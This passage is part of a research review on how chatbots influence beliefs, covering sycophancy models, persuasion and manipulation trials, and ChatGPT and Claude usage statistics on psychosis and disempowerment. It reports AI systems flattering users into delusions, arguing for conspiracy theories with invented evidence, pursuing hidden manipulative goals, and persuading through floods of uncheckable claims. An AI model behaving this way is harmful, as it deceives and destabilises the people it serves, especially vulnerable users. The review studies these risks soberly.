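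The model easily explains how a user could become convinced of an idea he first thought unlikely, if he keeps asking about it. Someone who starts out 1% confident in a theory and raises it in every round, with a chatbot that always supports it, passes 99% after 23 rounds. People do return to the same idea this way. Tom Millar, for example, kept raising the claim that he had unified physics instead of alternating between it and its opposite. A person may return to an idea because he hopes it is true, because it frightens him, or because he is becoming manic and can't leave it alone. In this model, persistence accounts for much of what the vulnerability reading attributes to illness, but a healthy enthusiast can also be persistent.

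The model has another limit as evidence about manipulation. Its chatbot has no information about whether vaccines are safe and no goal of moving the user toward either view. It can also choose between only two views, both of which the user had in mind before the conversation began. The model can therefore represent a belief growing from 1% to 99%, but not the user acquiring a new idea.

### When the chatbot changes too

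Chandra's chatbot behaves the same way in round 100 as in round one, whereas the chatbot in *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) changes along with the user. (A *folie à deux* is a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.) The paper calls this process bidirectional belief amplification and traces it to tendencies on both sides. People look for evidence that suits them, prefer comforting conclusions, and treat a fluent machine as if it were a person. Chatbots tend to agree, and they adapt to the conversation because its whole text is part of the input for each reply. A suspicious message therefore makes a suspicious reply more likely. The user takes that reply as an outside opinion and writes a more suspicious message, which becomes part of the input for the next reply.

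The paper illustrates this with a simulation. Each of the 300 conversations opened with a worker saying that his team hadn't invited him to lunch, wondering whether they meant to exclude him, and adding that he might be overthinking it. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played both the worker, in five versions with different paranoid beliefs about the workplace, and the chatbot, in six versions with different styles of reply. Another copy of the model rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. More paranoid messages from the chatbot predicted more paranoid messages from the worker (a regression coefficient of 0.365), and the reverse was also true (0.524).

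This shows that the loop is possible, but not that it happens to people. The same model wrote both sides of the conversation and graded it, the researchers had instructed it to play paranoid users, and a language model adapts to its context whichever role it plays. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative. The replayed transcripts described earlier better support the chatbot's half of the loop, because newer models behaved worse when the researchers included more of the preceding conversation.

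Their account also allows for differences between users, which Chandra's leaves out. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on very little evidence, which psychologists call jumping to conclusions. In the gravity example, someone with this habit might treat each agreement as ten times more likely if the theory is true. He would then pass 90% after three agreements instead of five, even though the chatbot's replies were identical. Both readings of the crisis cases would be right about him, because his spiral depended on both the chatbot's agreement and the way he weighed it.

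### An average that stays still

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a user who proposes a hypothesis with probability proportional to how likely she thinks it is. The sycophantic chatbot then gives her examples of the kind she would see if that hypothesis were true. She treats them as ordinary evidence and becomes more confident. But averaged over many users, belief in each hypothesis does not change, which directly affects how experiments should be interpreted.

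Suppose 1,000 people each give a strange theory a 1% chance. About ten of them put it forward, and the other 990 put forward the ordinary view. After a long run of agreeable evidence, everyone is nearly certain of the view they put forward. Average belief in the theory stays at about 1%, so a researcher who compared averages would report no effect, even though ten people had become nearly certain of a theory they had thought very unlikely. A tiny average effect is therefore no evidence against a susceptible minority. Nor is it evidence of a power to steer people, since everyone in the example moved toward the view they had put forward.

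### Experiments on people

Batista and Griffiths tested their model on 557 people recruited online, using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. They told a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, their guess and how sure they were, received three more numbers, and guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all the numbers were even. Most people guess something narrower, such as "even numbers going up by two", which 8, 10, 12 will seem to confirm. The researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots that chose the new numbers in different ways.

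| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| As GPT-5.1 normally would | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, where the chatbot had instructions to praise people's thinking enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule.

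The examples obeyed the true rule even when the chatbot chose them to please, so the experiment tested on real people how sycophancy works when it is limited to true information. It raised their confidence modestly. Random examples had a larger effect. About 70% of the people who saw them also failed to find the rule, but they lost most of their confidence in the wrong answer. The ordinary chatbot mainly prevented that loss of confidence.

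Some of the differences are less certain than the table suggests. The discovery rates for examples that fit the guess (8.4%) and examples that contradicted it (14.1%) could easily differ by chance. The comparison between random examples and the ordinary chatbot was not planned in advance, and 16% of the random group never gave a final confidence rating, against 2% of those who saw agreeable examples. The ordinary chatbot may also have taken a guess about a rule as a request for more examples of it, which isn't quite flattery. Finally, participants probably didn't care deeply about a five-minute number puzzle.

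Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics, including gun control, abortion and immigration. They assigned people to a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or an unprompted one. According to Iyer, the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and their certainty 4.04 points higher, while the one that challenged them made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, unprompted GPT-4o did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, perhaps because it usually gives both sides on a subject as contested as gun control.

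One of the three experiments tested facts and praise separately. Chatbots that offered one-sided facts changed people's attitudes. Validation without facts did not affect how extreme those attitudes were, but it did affect how much people enjoyed the conversation. If that holds outside politics, the warm tone of the crisis transcripts may have kept users talking while the apparent evidence changed their minds. Selected information would then be more dangerous than compliments, as in the truth-only simulation.

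*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the study by Cheng and colleagues in which 800 people discussed their own quarrels with a chatbot, found larger effects. It also included two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a quarrel where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. Participants who read one reply that took their side rated themselves more in the right than those who read a critical reply, by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other, and were 28% and 21% less willing to make amends. In the live chats about real quarrels, people rated themselves 25% more in the right, a shift of about one point on a seven-point scale, and were 10% less willing to make amends.

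Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. Writing a letter is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, although participants didn't have to send theirs.

All these figures compare a chatbot that backs people with one that criticises them. The study had no neutral group, because participants tended to read "neutral" replies as taking their side. So nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from flattery raising people's opinion of themselves and how much from criticism lowering it. The figures are useful for judging a company that could have built either chatbot, but they probably overstate how far agreement alone moves people.

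Agreeable replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. These are omissions, like the headlines the simulated chatbot doesn't report. Telling people whether a human or an AI had written the reply made no difference to how much it influenced them, even though they trusted it less when they thought an AI had written it. Labels may therefore not protect users.

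In all three studies the participants supplied the opinion, and the sycophantic chatbot strengthened it by a small or moderate amount in one sitting. None of them tested whether the change lasted, or whether it builds up over weeks. The experiments come closest to a manipulator's task with the disagreeable chatbot in Rathje's study, which moved people away from their own position about as far as the agreeable one moved them along it. But participants preferred the agreeable chatbots, chose them when they could, and thought the disagreeable ones highly biased. A manipulator who contradicts people may lose them, and one who only agrees with them is not leading them anywhere. (Trials in which researchers tell a model to argue for a fixed position test the leading more directly.)

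### How small steps add up

The distinction between strengthening a belief and planting one is clear in a single message but much less clear over a month. Suppose a man is asked at the outset to believe four claims: the numbers he keeps noticing form a pattern, the pattern is a message, the message is for him, and it tells him to leave his job. He gives the first claim a 30% chance, and he would give each later claim a 30% chance if he accepted the ones before it. He therefore gives the whole story a chance of 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, and would dismiss it.

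Now suppose a chatbot takes the claims one at a time and agrees with each three times, and the man makes the same mistake as before, multiplying his odds by four each time. His belief in each claim goes from 30% to about 96%, and his belief in the whole story reaches about 87%. The chatbot only strengthens claims he already found at least 30% likely, yet he ends up believing a story he would have rejected at the start.

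So amplification and induction differ in degree, and whether someone calls a case one or the other depends on how far back they look, as it did in the Vanderbilt counts of amplifiers and catalysts.

The question of who chose the direction is less affected by this problem. In the example, somebody had to bring up the message after the pattern. If the man thought of every step himself, the chatbot only sped him along, but if the chatbot proposed the steps, it had some control over where he ended up, even though it only strengthened what was there. It could also have steered him without proposing anything outright or contradicting him, by being warm about some of his ideas and lukewarm about others. A purely sycophantic chatbot can't do this, because it is warm about everything. Selective agreement is therefore the form of amplification that should worry people who fear recruitment. The experiments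 above did not test it, because their agreeable chatbots supported whatever view the participant held.

If a chatbot is only sycophantic and amplifies what users already believe, users who start with different opinions should end up further apart, as in Chandra's simulations, where some became sure of the truth and others of the falsehood. If it steers users in a direction of its own, their opinions should move closer together. The Stanford chat logs contain a hint of steering, since about half of them turned to the idea that the AI was sentient, in at least one case despite the user's doubts. But people have long built delusions around new technology, which could equally explain this pattern. A proper test would have a few hundred users with opposite opinions on the same question talk to the same chatbot for several weeks, then check whether their opinions had moved apart or closer together.

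## Randomised persuasion trials and why their results differ from the crisis cases

Unlike the experiments on sycophancy, randomised persuasion trials have a chatbot try to bring people round to a position the researchers have chosen. A computer randomly assigns each participant to the persuasive chatbot or to a comparison group, whose members might chat about something unrelated. Only chance makes the groups differ at the start, so if thousands of people take part and the groups end up far apart, the conversation almost certainly caused the difference.

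The main result of such a trial is usually an average effect, the mean difference between the two groups.

### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with people who had a record of changing minds. The researchers work mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Participants recruited online rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral subject.

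One group of human persuaders was the best performers in a tournament among 1,154 online workers. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals and had about eight hours of paid research time. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, and earned £140 an hour. The tournament winners, debaters and canvassers also competed for a top prize of £1,000.

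| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points out of 100) | Chatbot's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The chatbots shifted people by about 13 points. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a chatbot, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. Coached debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they improved by about one point, which could easily be chance.

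The fourth study tested whether the chatbot's advantage extended to donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. On average, people who talked to one of 18 canvassers gave 6.6 pence more than the control group. People who talked to the chatbot gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and so 14.7 pence more than those who talked to a canvasser.

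This is strong evidence that a chatbot can out-argue skilled people in a text conversation between strangers. But a canvasser's skill may depend partly on meeting people in person, which a text conversation doesn't allow. It is also easy to agree to donate from a bonus received minutes earlier.

### Why the chatbots won

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the chatbots' messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues slowed the chatbot to the debaters' pace and shortened its messages to about their length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way). The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the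 variation in how far they moved people.

The claims didn't have to be true. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were only slightly more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). That makes sense, since it would be hard to check 37 claims in 14 minutes, the median length of a conversation.

An earlier and much larger experiment points to the same mechanism. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. They examined four possible explanations for what makes a model more persuasive.

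The model's instructions affected how persuasive it was. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's views by 8.3 points, while one told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6, or 27% more. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than the instruction to use facts.

Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. In one method, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would shift the listener's views. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. With this method, a small, freely available model shifted people's views by about nine points instead of about six, roughly as much as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method added much less to the leading commercial models, about 0.6 points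 on average.

Model size mattered less. The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power in training would make a model 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, and the more persuasive one, from March 2025, also made far more inaccurate claims. OpenAI was presumably not trying to make it better at political argument, so a developer may change how persuasive a model is without meaning to.

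Tailoring messages to the listener added only 0.4 points, which has reassured people who feared messages tailored to each voter. But the tailoring used only a short statement of the participant's opinion and, in some versions, facts such as age and party. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for three months has told it much more, and nobody has tested how well a model could use that information to persuade them.

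Praise was the most common feature of the chatbots' replies in the Stanford chat logs, but the influence in those conversations may overlap with the kind described in the trials. A man who receives page after page of equations supporting his theory of gravity is also getting more claims than he can check.

### The meta-analysis that found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders, from seven studies with 17,422 participants, into one estimate. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093, so it was not statistically significant.

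The figure compares AI with human persuaders, so it would be close to zero if both were very persuasive or if neither was. It therefore does not show that chatbots fail to persuade.

Hölbling and colleagues' result can also be compatible with the chatbots' later victory over the debaters. Their search for studies ended in May 2025 and covered models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. In seven of the 12 comparisons, participants read a single written message instead of having a conversation. A human author can take hours over a short message, so a chatbot gains nothing from writing faster. When a chatbot was slowed down and lost its advantage in speed and volume, it tied with the debaters. A set of studies that mostly removed the same advantage should also find roughly a tie.

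The meta-analysis supports this explanation only weakly. Its results varied between studies much more than chance would produce. Hölbling and colleagues found no significant difference between conversations and single messages when they tested that factor alone. The difference was significant when they also accounted for the model and the topic, but they acknowledge that fitting five coefficients to 12 data points can produce a pattern that isn't there.

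Trials published since then have also produced different estimates of how much a single text can change opinions. In the study of 76,977 people, a 200-word AI message shifted opinions by about seven points, and a conversation shifted them 41–52% more. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts on ten divisive issues, and GPT-4's texts moved their opinions no further than neutral texts did. Texts from a small model trained on persuasive arguments moved opinions 0.3 standard deviations further than texts from the same model trained only on conspiracy websites. Further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments did not increase the effect.

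### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

Policy proposals are matters of opinion, so changing one's mind about them does not mean losing touch with reality. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the crisis cases in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four studies, they asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. Fact-checking classed about nine in ten of the theories as false.

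In the first study, the chatbot was a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Average belief started at about 55 out of 100. It rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Two groups that started with similar beliefs were therefore about 26 points apart after one conversation, and the researchers had chosen which side the chatbot argued to each group. The ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by almost as much, 11.9 points, and hardly ever refused.

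The effect varied widely among newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect shrank to 4.6 points, partly because in some conversations it ended up arguing against the theory. The remaining effect came largely from true facts arranged to suggest a false conclusion. The simulated chatbot that could not lie misled its users in a similar way, by choosing which headlines to report.

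These trials test steering better than any experiment on sycophancy because the researchers set the direction of persuasion. But the participants chose the theories themselves and already half believed them. Nobody started at 1% belief, where most people would start if a chatbot told them they had been chosen for a mission.

One man's results resemble a small-scale crisis case. At first, he was 49% sure that the government sprayed chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o gave him invented evidence, and by the end of the conversation he was writing that people needed to stand up to those in power. He then rated his confidence at 99%. A second conversation, in which the chatbot corrected the false claims, lowered his confidence to 10%.

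In the first study, 7% of the people whose chatbot argued for the theory moved at least 40 points towards it, while 16% of those whose chatbot argued against it moved at least that far away from it. Some of the 7% may have set the slider carelessly. Costello and colleagues had no control group that talked about something else, because such groups had hardly changed on average in earlier trials. But an average change near zero could still include a few people who moved 40 points for no reason.

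Trust in AI was the best predictor of who was persuaded. The researchers divided participants into quarters by how persuadable their characteristics suggested they were. The gap between arguing for and arguing against was about 39 points in the most persuadable quarter and about 18 in the least. Age, religion and politics made no reliable difference. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, which is surprising because the people in the crisis cases were very heavy users. Perhaps most frequent users learn how often chatbots are wrong, and the people at risk are those who use them heavily and trust them anyway.

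In the fourth study, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When a chatbot had argued for the theory, their willingness to share a supportive post rose by at most nine points, which could have been chance. When it had argued against, their willingness fell by 24 points. People who had come to believe a theory more strongly did not become much more willing to say so in public, so changing private beliefs may not be enough for a recruiter.

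### Persuading people to act, and manipulating them

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports trials in which chatbots tried to get people to sign real British petitions, under instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite these trials as evidence that AI can move people to sign and to donate. They also caution, based on the trials, that a chatbot's effect on attitudes may not predict its effect on behaviour, and that conversations full of facts, which change opinions best, are less effective at producing political action.

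Google DeepMind tested manipulation directly in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). Participants discussed public policy, investments or health with the model for at least five turns. The model had a hidden goal and was told either to use specific manipulative techniques or not to deceive. A control group instead read one-sided information on cards. Afterwards, everyone could act on their final view, including with money.

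The model used manipulative techniques when told to, and it changed both beliefs and behaviour. The results differed between countries and subjects, and King (2026) says in the company's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, that the model was least effective on health. The most useful finding for interpreting the crisis cases is that the frequency of manipulative techniques did not consistently predict success. Counting such techniques in a chat log, as the Stanford group did, therefore shows how a chatbot behaved but is a poor guide to how much it influenced anyone.

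The trials could not show whether a model can do serious harm, because the researchers thought it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment. The health studies, for instance, were about preferences between dietary supplements. King writes that the company is now looking for an ethical way to test deeply held personal beliefs, where people might be more susceptible.

Two results from a smaller trial suggest that people can resist persuasion by chatbots. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had 274 Americans talk to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, promoted a hotel, or tried to get money out of them for no stated cause. The odds that someone would give money were about 85% lower when the chatbot stated no cause than when it asked for a charitable donation. Before the conversation, some participants had done an exercise in which they played a language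 model in training. Their odds of being persuaded were 42% lower than those of people who had watched a video about the history of AI, but the margin of error was wide enough that the true benefit could be tiny.

### How long the effects lasted

Most of the change in a persuasion trial fades. In the study of 76,977 people, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained one month later. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recontacted participants in their three studies of attitudes, and 2,782 answered again, typically ten months after the conversation. In this group, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation study received a second £1 about four and a half months later, and by then neither the chatbot nor the canvassers had a detectable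 effect on how much they gave.

These figures describe opinions about policy. Nobody knows how long a false belief planted by a chatbot would last, because Costello and colleagues had to correct participants' false beliefs straight away. The corrections worked well, leaving people in the first study 5.8 points less convinced than when they had started. But the participants had just learned from the researchers that the chatbot had misled them, and a wife who tells her husband that his chatbot is wrong doesn't have the researchers' authority. Allan Brooks's case is closer to the trial, in that a second chatbot helped to undo the beliefs the first had built up.

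The fading does help to explain why one conversation rarely changes a life and why daily contact might. Suppose that each conversation adds 13 points to a belief and that 40% of any gain survives for a month. Someone who has one conversation a month will level off, just after each conversation, at

$$\frac{13}{1 - 0.4} \approx 22 \text{ points}$$

above where he started. If he talks to the chatbot every day, about 97% of the gain survives until the next conversation, and the same formula gives more than 400 points on a scale that stops at 100. Nobody would really gain 13 points every day, since the hundredth conversation must add less than the first, and the ten-month results suggest that the fading slows down. Even so, a chatbot that adds one point a day would do more on this arithmetic than a brilliant persuader who turns up once a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list the effect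 of repeated conversations among the questions for future research.

### The two kinds of evidence side by side

| | Persuasion trials | Crisis cases |
|---|---|---|
| Length of contact | Usually one conversation of about ten minutes | Weeks or months, sometimes up to 16 hours a day |
| Who sets the goal | The researchers, in advance | Usually nobody; it develops in the conversation |
| Stakes | A rating, a petition or a small sum | Savings, medication, marriages, lives |
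| Who takes part | Paid online volunteers who pass a screening test | Heavy users who chose the chatbot and the subject, some of them already ill |
| What researchers measure | The average change across everyone | What happened to people who came to harm |
| What happens afterwards | Researchers correct any false claims | Often nothing, until a relative or a doctor steps in |

Any one of these differences could produce a gap between the results, so the gap is weak evidence about which one is responsible. The trials don't show that chatbots have only mild effects, because no trial has reproduced any of the conditions in the right-hand column. The crisis cases are also poor evidence of what a deliberate persuader can do, since hardly any of them involved one.

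### What an average can hide

An average effect of 13 points could mean that everybody moved 13 points, or that a quarter of people moved 52 and the rest not at all. A rare and extreme response is harder still to see. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 is prone to one (the number is only for illustration, and usage statistics are a better source for the real one). The expected number in a trial the size of the largest is

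$$76{,}977 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \approx 8.$$

If all eight people moved 80 points, they would raise the average by less than a hundredth of a point. The researchers' estimates typically have a margin of error at least 20 times as large, so the trial could not detect the change in these people.

Eight is also too high, because some participants were in the control group and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. If only one susceptible person in ten would react that fast, the expected number of such people in the trial would be less than one, and there would be a 46% chance that there were none.

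Recruitment lowers the number further, because people had to pass a writing test to take part, which someone in the early stages of psychosis might fail or never attempt. Ethics committees would be unlikely to approve a trial that sought such people out and tried to persuade them of something. Between 2% and 4% of participants, roughly 2,000 people, dropped out after being assigned to a group but before giving a final answer. That is many times the number of vulnerable people anyone would be looking for. Most probably got bored, but the published results would not show whether any left because the conversation had frightened them.

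Even a susceptible person who completed the trial would be hard to recognise. He would move the slider from 30 to 100, as a few impressionable or careless people do in any trial. The difference would appear in the following weeks, when he stayed up all night thinking about the conversation after the others had forgotten it.

The trials are therefore good evidence about mass persuasion. For recruitment, they show that a chatbot can push ordinary people in a direction someone else has chosen, but they provide almost no evidence about the few people it could push furthest.

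### What a longer trial could measure

A trial lasting months could fill part of the gap. Researchers could not ethically give people a chatbot designed to make them delusional, but they could test one designed to reduce that risk. They could recruit adults who already use a chatbot for several hours a day and, with their consent, randomly assign half to a version that disagrees more readily and suggests a break late at night, while the other half kept their current version. Nobody would face a greater risk than before, and any difference between the groups would show how much the ordinary version had been contributing to delusions.

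Such a trial would need to record what participants believed before it began, which most case histories lack. Each week, participants could report the idea that mattered most to them, how sure of it they were, and who else they had told. Phones could record their sleep and the hours they spent with the chatbot. A relative or friend chosen by each participant could also answer a few questions, since people who are becoming unwell are often the last to notice. A psychiatrist independent of the company would need the power to contact participants and remove them from the trial.

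The main result should be the share of people with a large and lasting change, not the average change. If 2% of people using the ordinary version and 1% of the others became at least 40 points more certain of an unsupported idea and stayed that way for a month, a trial with about 2,300 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial of that size is expensive for a university but small for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

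A trial of 4,600 people would be too small to count crises, because at a rate of one in 10,000 it would more likely than not contain none. Researchers would have to look for milder signs instead, and assume that people who lose sleep, stop talking to their friends and grow certain of strange ideas are on the same path as those who end up in hospital. That is plausible, but only a much larger study, probably one based on chatbot companies' records, could confirm it.

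A trial would probably also underestimate the effect. Participants who learn during the consent process that researchers are watching for strange beliefs may monitor themselves more closely than usual, and people with a history of psychosis would probably be excluded for their own safety.

The same trial could include a modest test of steering. Participants would agree in general terms that the chatbot might try to influence them. For two months, it would encourage some of them towards a harmless goal, such as learning the names of local birds, by responding warmly to any remark that led that way and letting other subjects drop. The researchers would then see whether selective agreement can lead people to do something they hadn't planned, and whether a few go much further than the rest. A positive result would not prove that a chatbot could talk the same people into something dangerous, because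 most people have reasons to refuse a dangerous request that don't apply to learning about birds.

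## Usage statistics: rare susceptibility among a billion users

Persuasion trials are too small to include many of the rare people whom a chatbot might influence most. Chatbot companies can search the conversations of hundreds of millions of users, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have published estimates of how often alarming content appears in them.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated what share of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of three kinds of trouble.

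| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Of 800 million | Of 1 billion | Of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million | 1.8 million |

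ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published these shares. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) put the number above one billion in September 2026, and the last column allows for growth to 1.2 billion. Both larger columns apply the old shares to a bigger audience using newer models. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) did the same in August, multiplying 0.15% by 900 million to get 1.35 million people a week. The 900 million matches the figure in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), which gave no new shares.

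Accounts of these figures often confuse them. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) included suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%, which covers only psychosis and mania. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* mistakenly includes delusions in the 0.15%. The three shares can't be added together because one person can show more than one sign.

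To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of such conversations, asked outside clinicians to review them, and used its own detection system to flag matches. Nobody outside the company has verified the results. OpenAI says it had to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases, but it doesn't say how many. Because the signs are so rare, even a low error rate could greatly inflate the estimates. If the system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, false alarms would make up 400,000 of the estimated 560,000 users with signs of psychosis or mania.

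A user can also show these signs without the chatbot having done any harm. A woman with schizophrenia who tells ChatGPT about the voices she hears, and is advised to call her psychiatrist, would count towards the 0.07%. Schizophrenia affects roughly one person in 300 worldwide. If it were equally common among ChatGPT's users, and one in five of those affected mentioned a symptom to the chatbot in a given week, they would account for nearly the whole figure. Users who had a first episode by coincidence would add to it.

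The estimate probably misses some people who were harmed. Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a mathematical discovery, may never have written anything that looked like a psychiatric emergency.

We can't tell from the weekly share how many people show signs over a year, or how many of them received a bad reply. The yearly total would be 560,000 if the same people showed signs every week and about 29 million if a new group did each week. OpenAI says its October 2025 model broke the company's rules for such conversations 65% less often than the August version, but that is a relative drop, not a rate for either model. It also reports that the new model followed the rules in 92% of test conversations, against 27% for the old one, but it had picked those conversations because models tended to fail them.

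Known deaths linked to ChatGPT are far rarer than signs of suicidal planning among its users. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a Wall Street Journal count of at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025, with no proof that the chatbot caused them. Even if reporters had missed 999 of every 1,000 such events, there would have been about 9,000 in the year, compared with 1.2 million people showing such signs in a single week.

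Newer estimates could help show how much the chatbot contributes to these signs. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, and Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found in August 2026 that newer models from several companies replied much better to simulated users in obvious crisis, though some still struggled with role-play about suicide. If bad replies had been producing many of the signs, the share of users showing them should have fallen as the replies improved. If it is still about 0.07%, most of these people were probably unwell for other reasons. This comparison requires OpenAI to use the same definitions and detection system for both periods, and the company warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

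### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

OpenAI's estimates describe users, while a study led by Anthropic researchers looked more closely at what the chatbot did. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for disempowerment, which they define as having inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgements that aren't really one's own, or acting against one's own values.

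A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from none to severe and checked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. The severe rates below are from the paper and Anthropic's summary of it.

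| Kind of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user hands over moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many personal decisions | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

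The last column includes conversations with moderate as well as severe potential. About 7,200 conversations had moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and roughly one in ten of those showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief.

Anthropic's 0.076% is close to OpenAI's 0.07% only by coincidence. Anthropic's figure is a share of conversations and concerns Claude's replies, while OpenAI's is a share of users and concerns their symptoms. If each Claude user had ten conversations that week and every severe one involved a different person, about 0.8% of users would have been affected. If a few heavy users accounted for most of the severe conversations, the share would be far smaller. The study examined each conversation separately, so its data don't show how many users were affected.

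The rates are also imprecise. Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Moderate reality distortion was about five times as common as severe, so a modest tendency to confuse the two could change the severe rate a lot. Because conversations are private, the researchers had to rely on automated ratings and summaries that no one could check against every transcript.

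Sharma, McCain and colleagues estimate from a sample of Claude conversations that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. But about 40% of the sample involved software development, where the risk was very low. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the rate of moderate or severe potential for distortion of any kind was about 8%. A chatbot that people use mostly for company could have a much higher rate than Claude, or a lower one if its replies were more careful.

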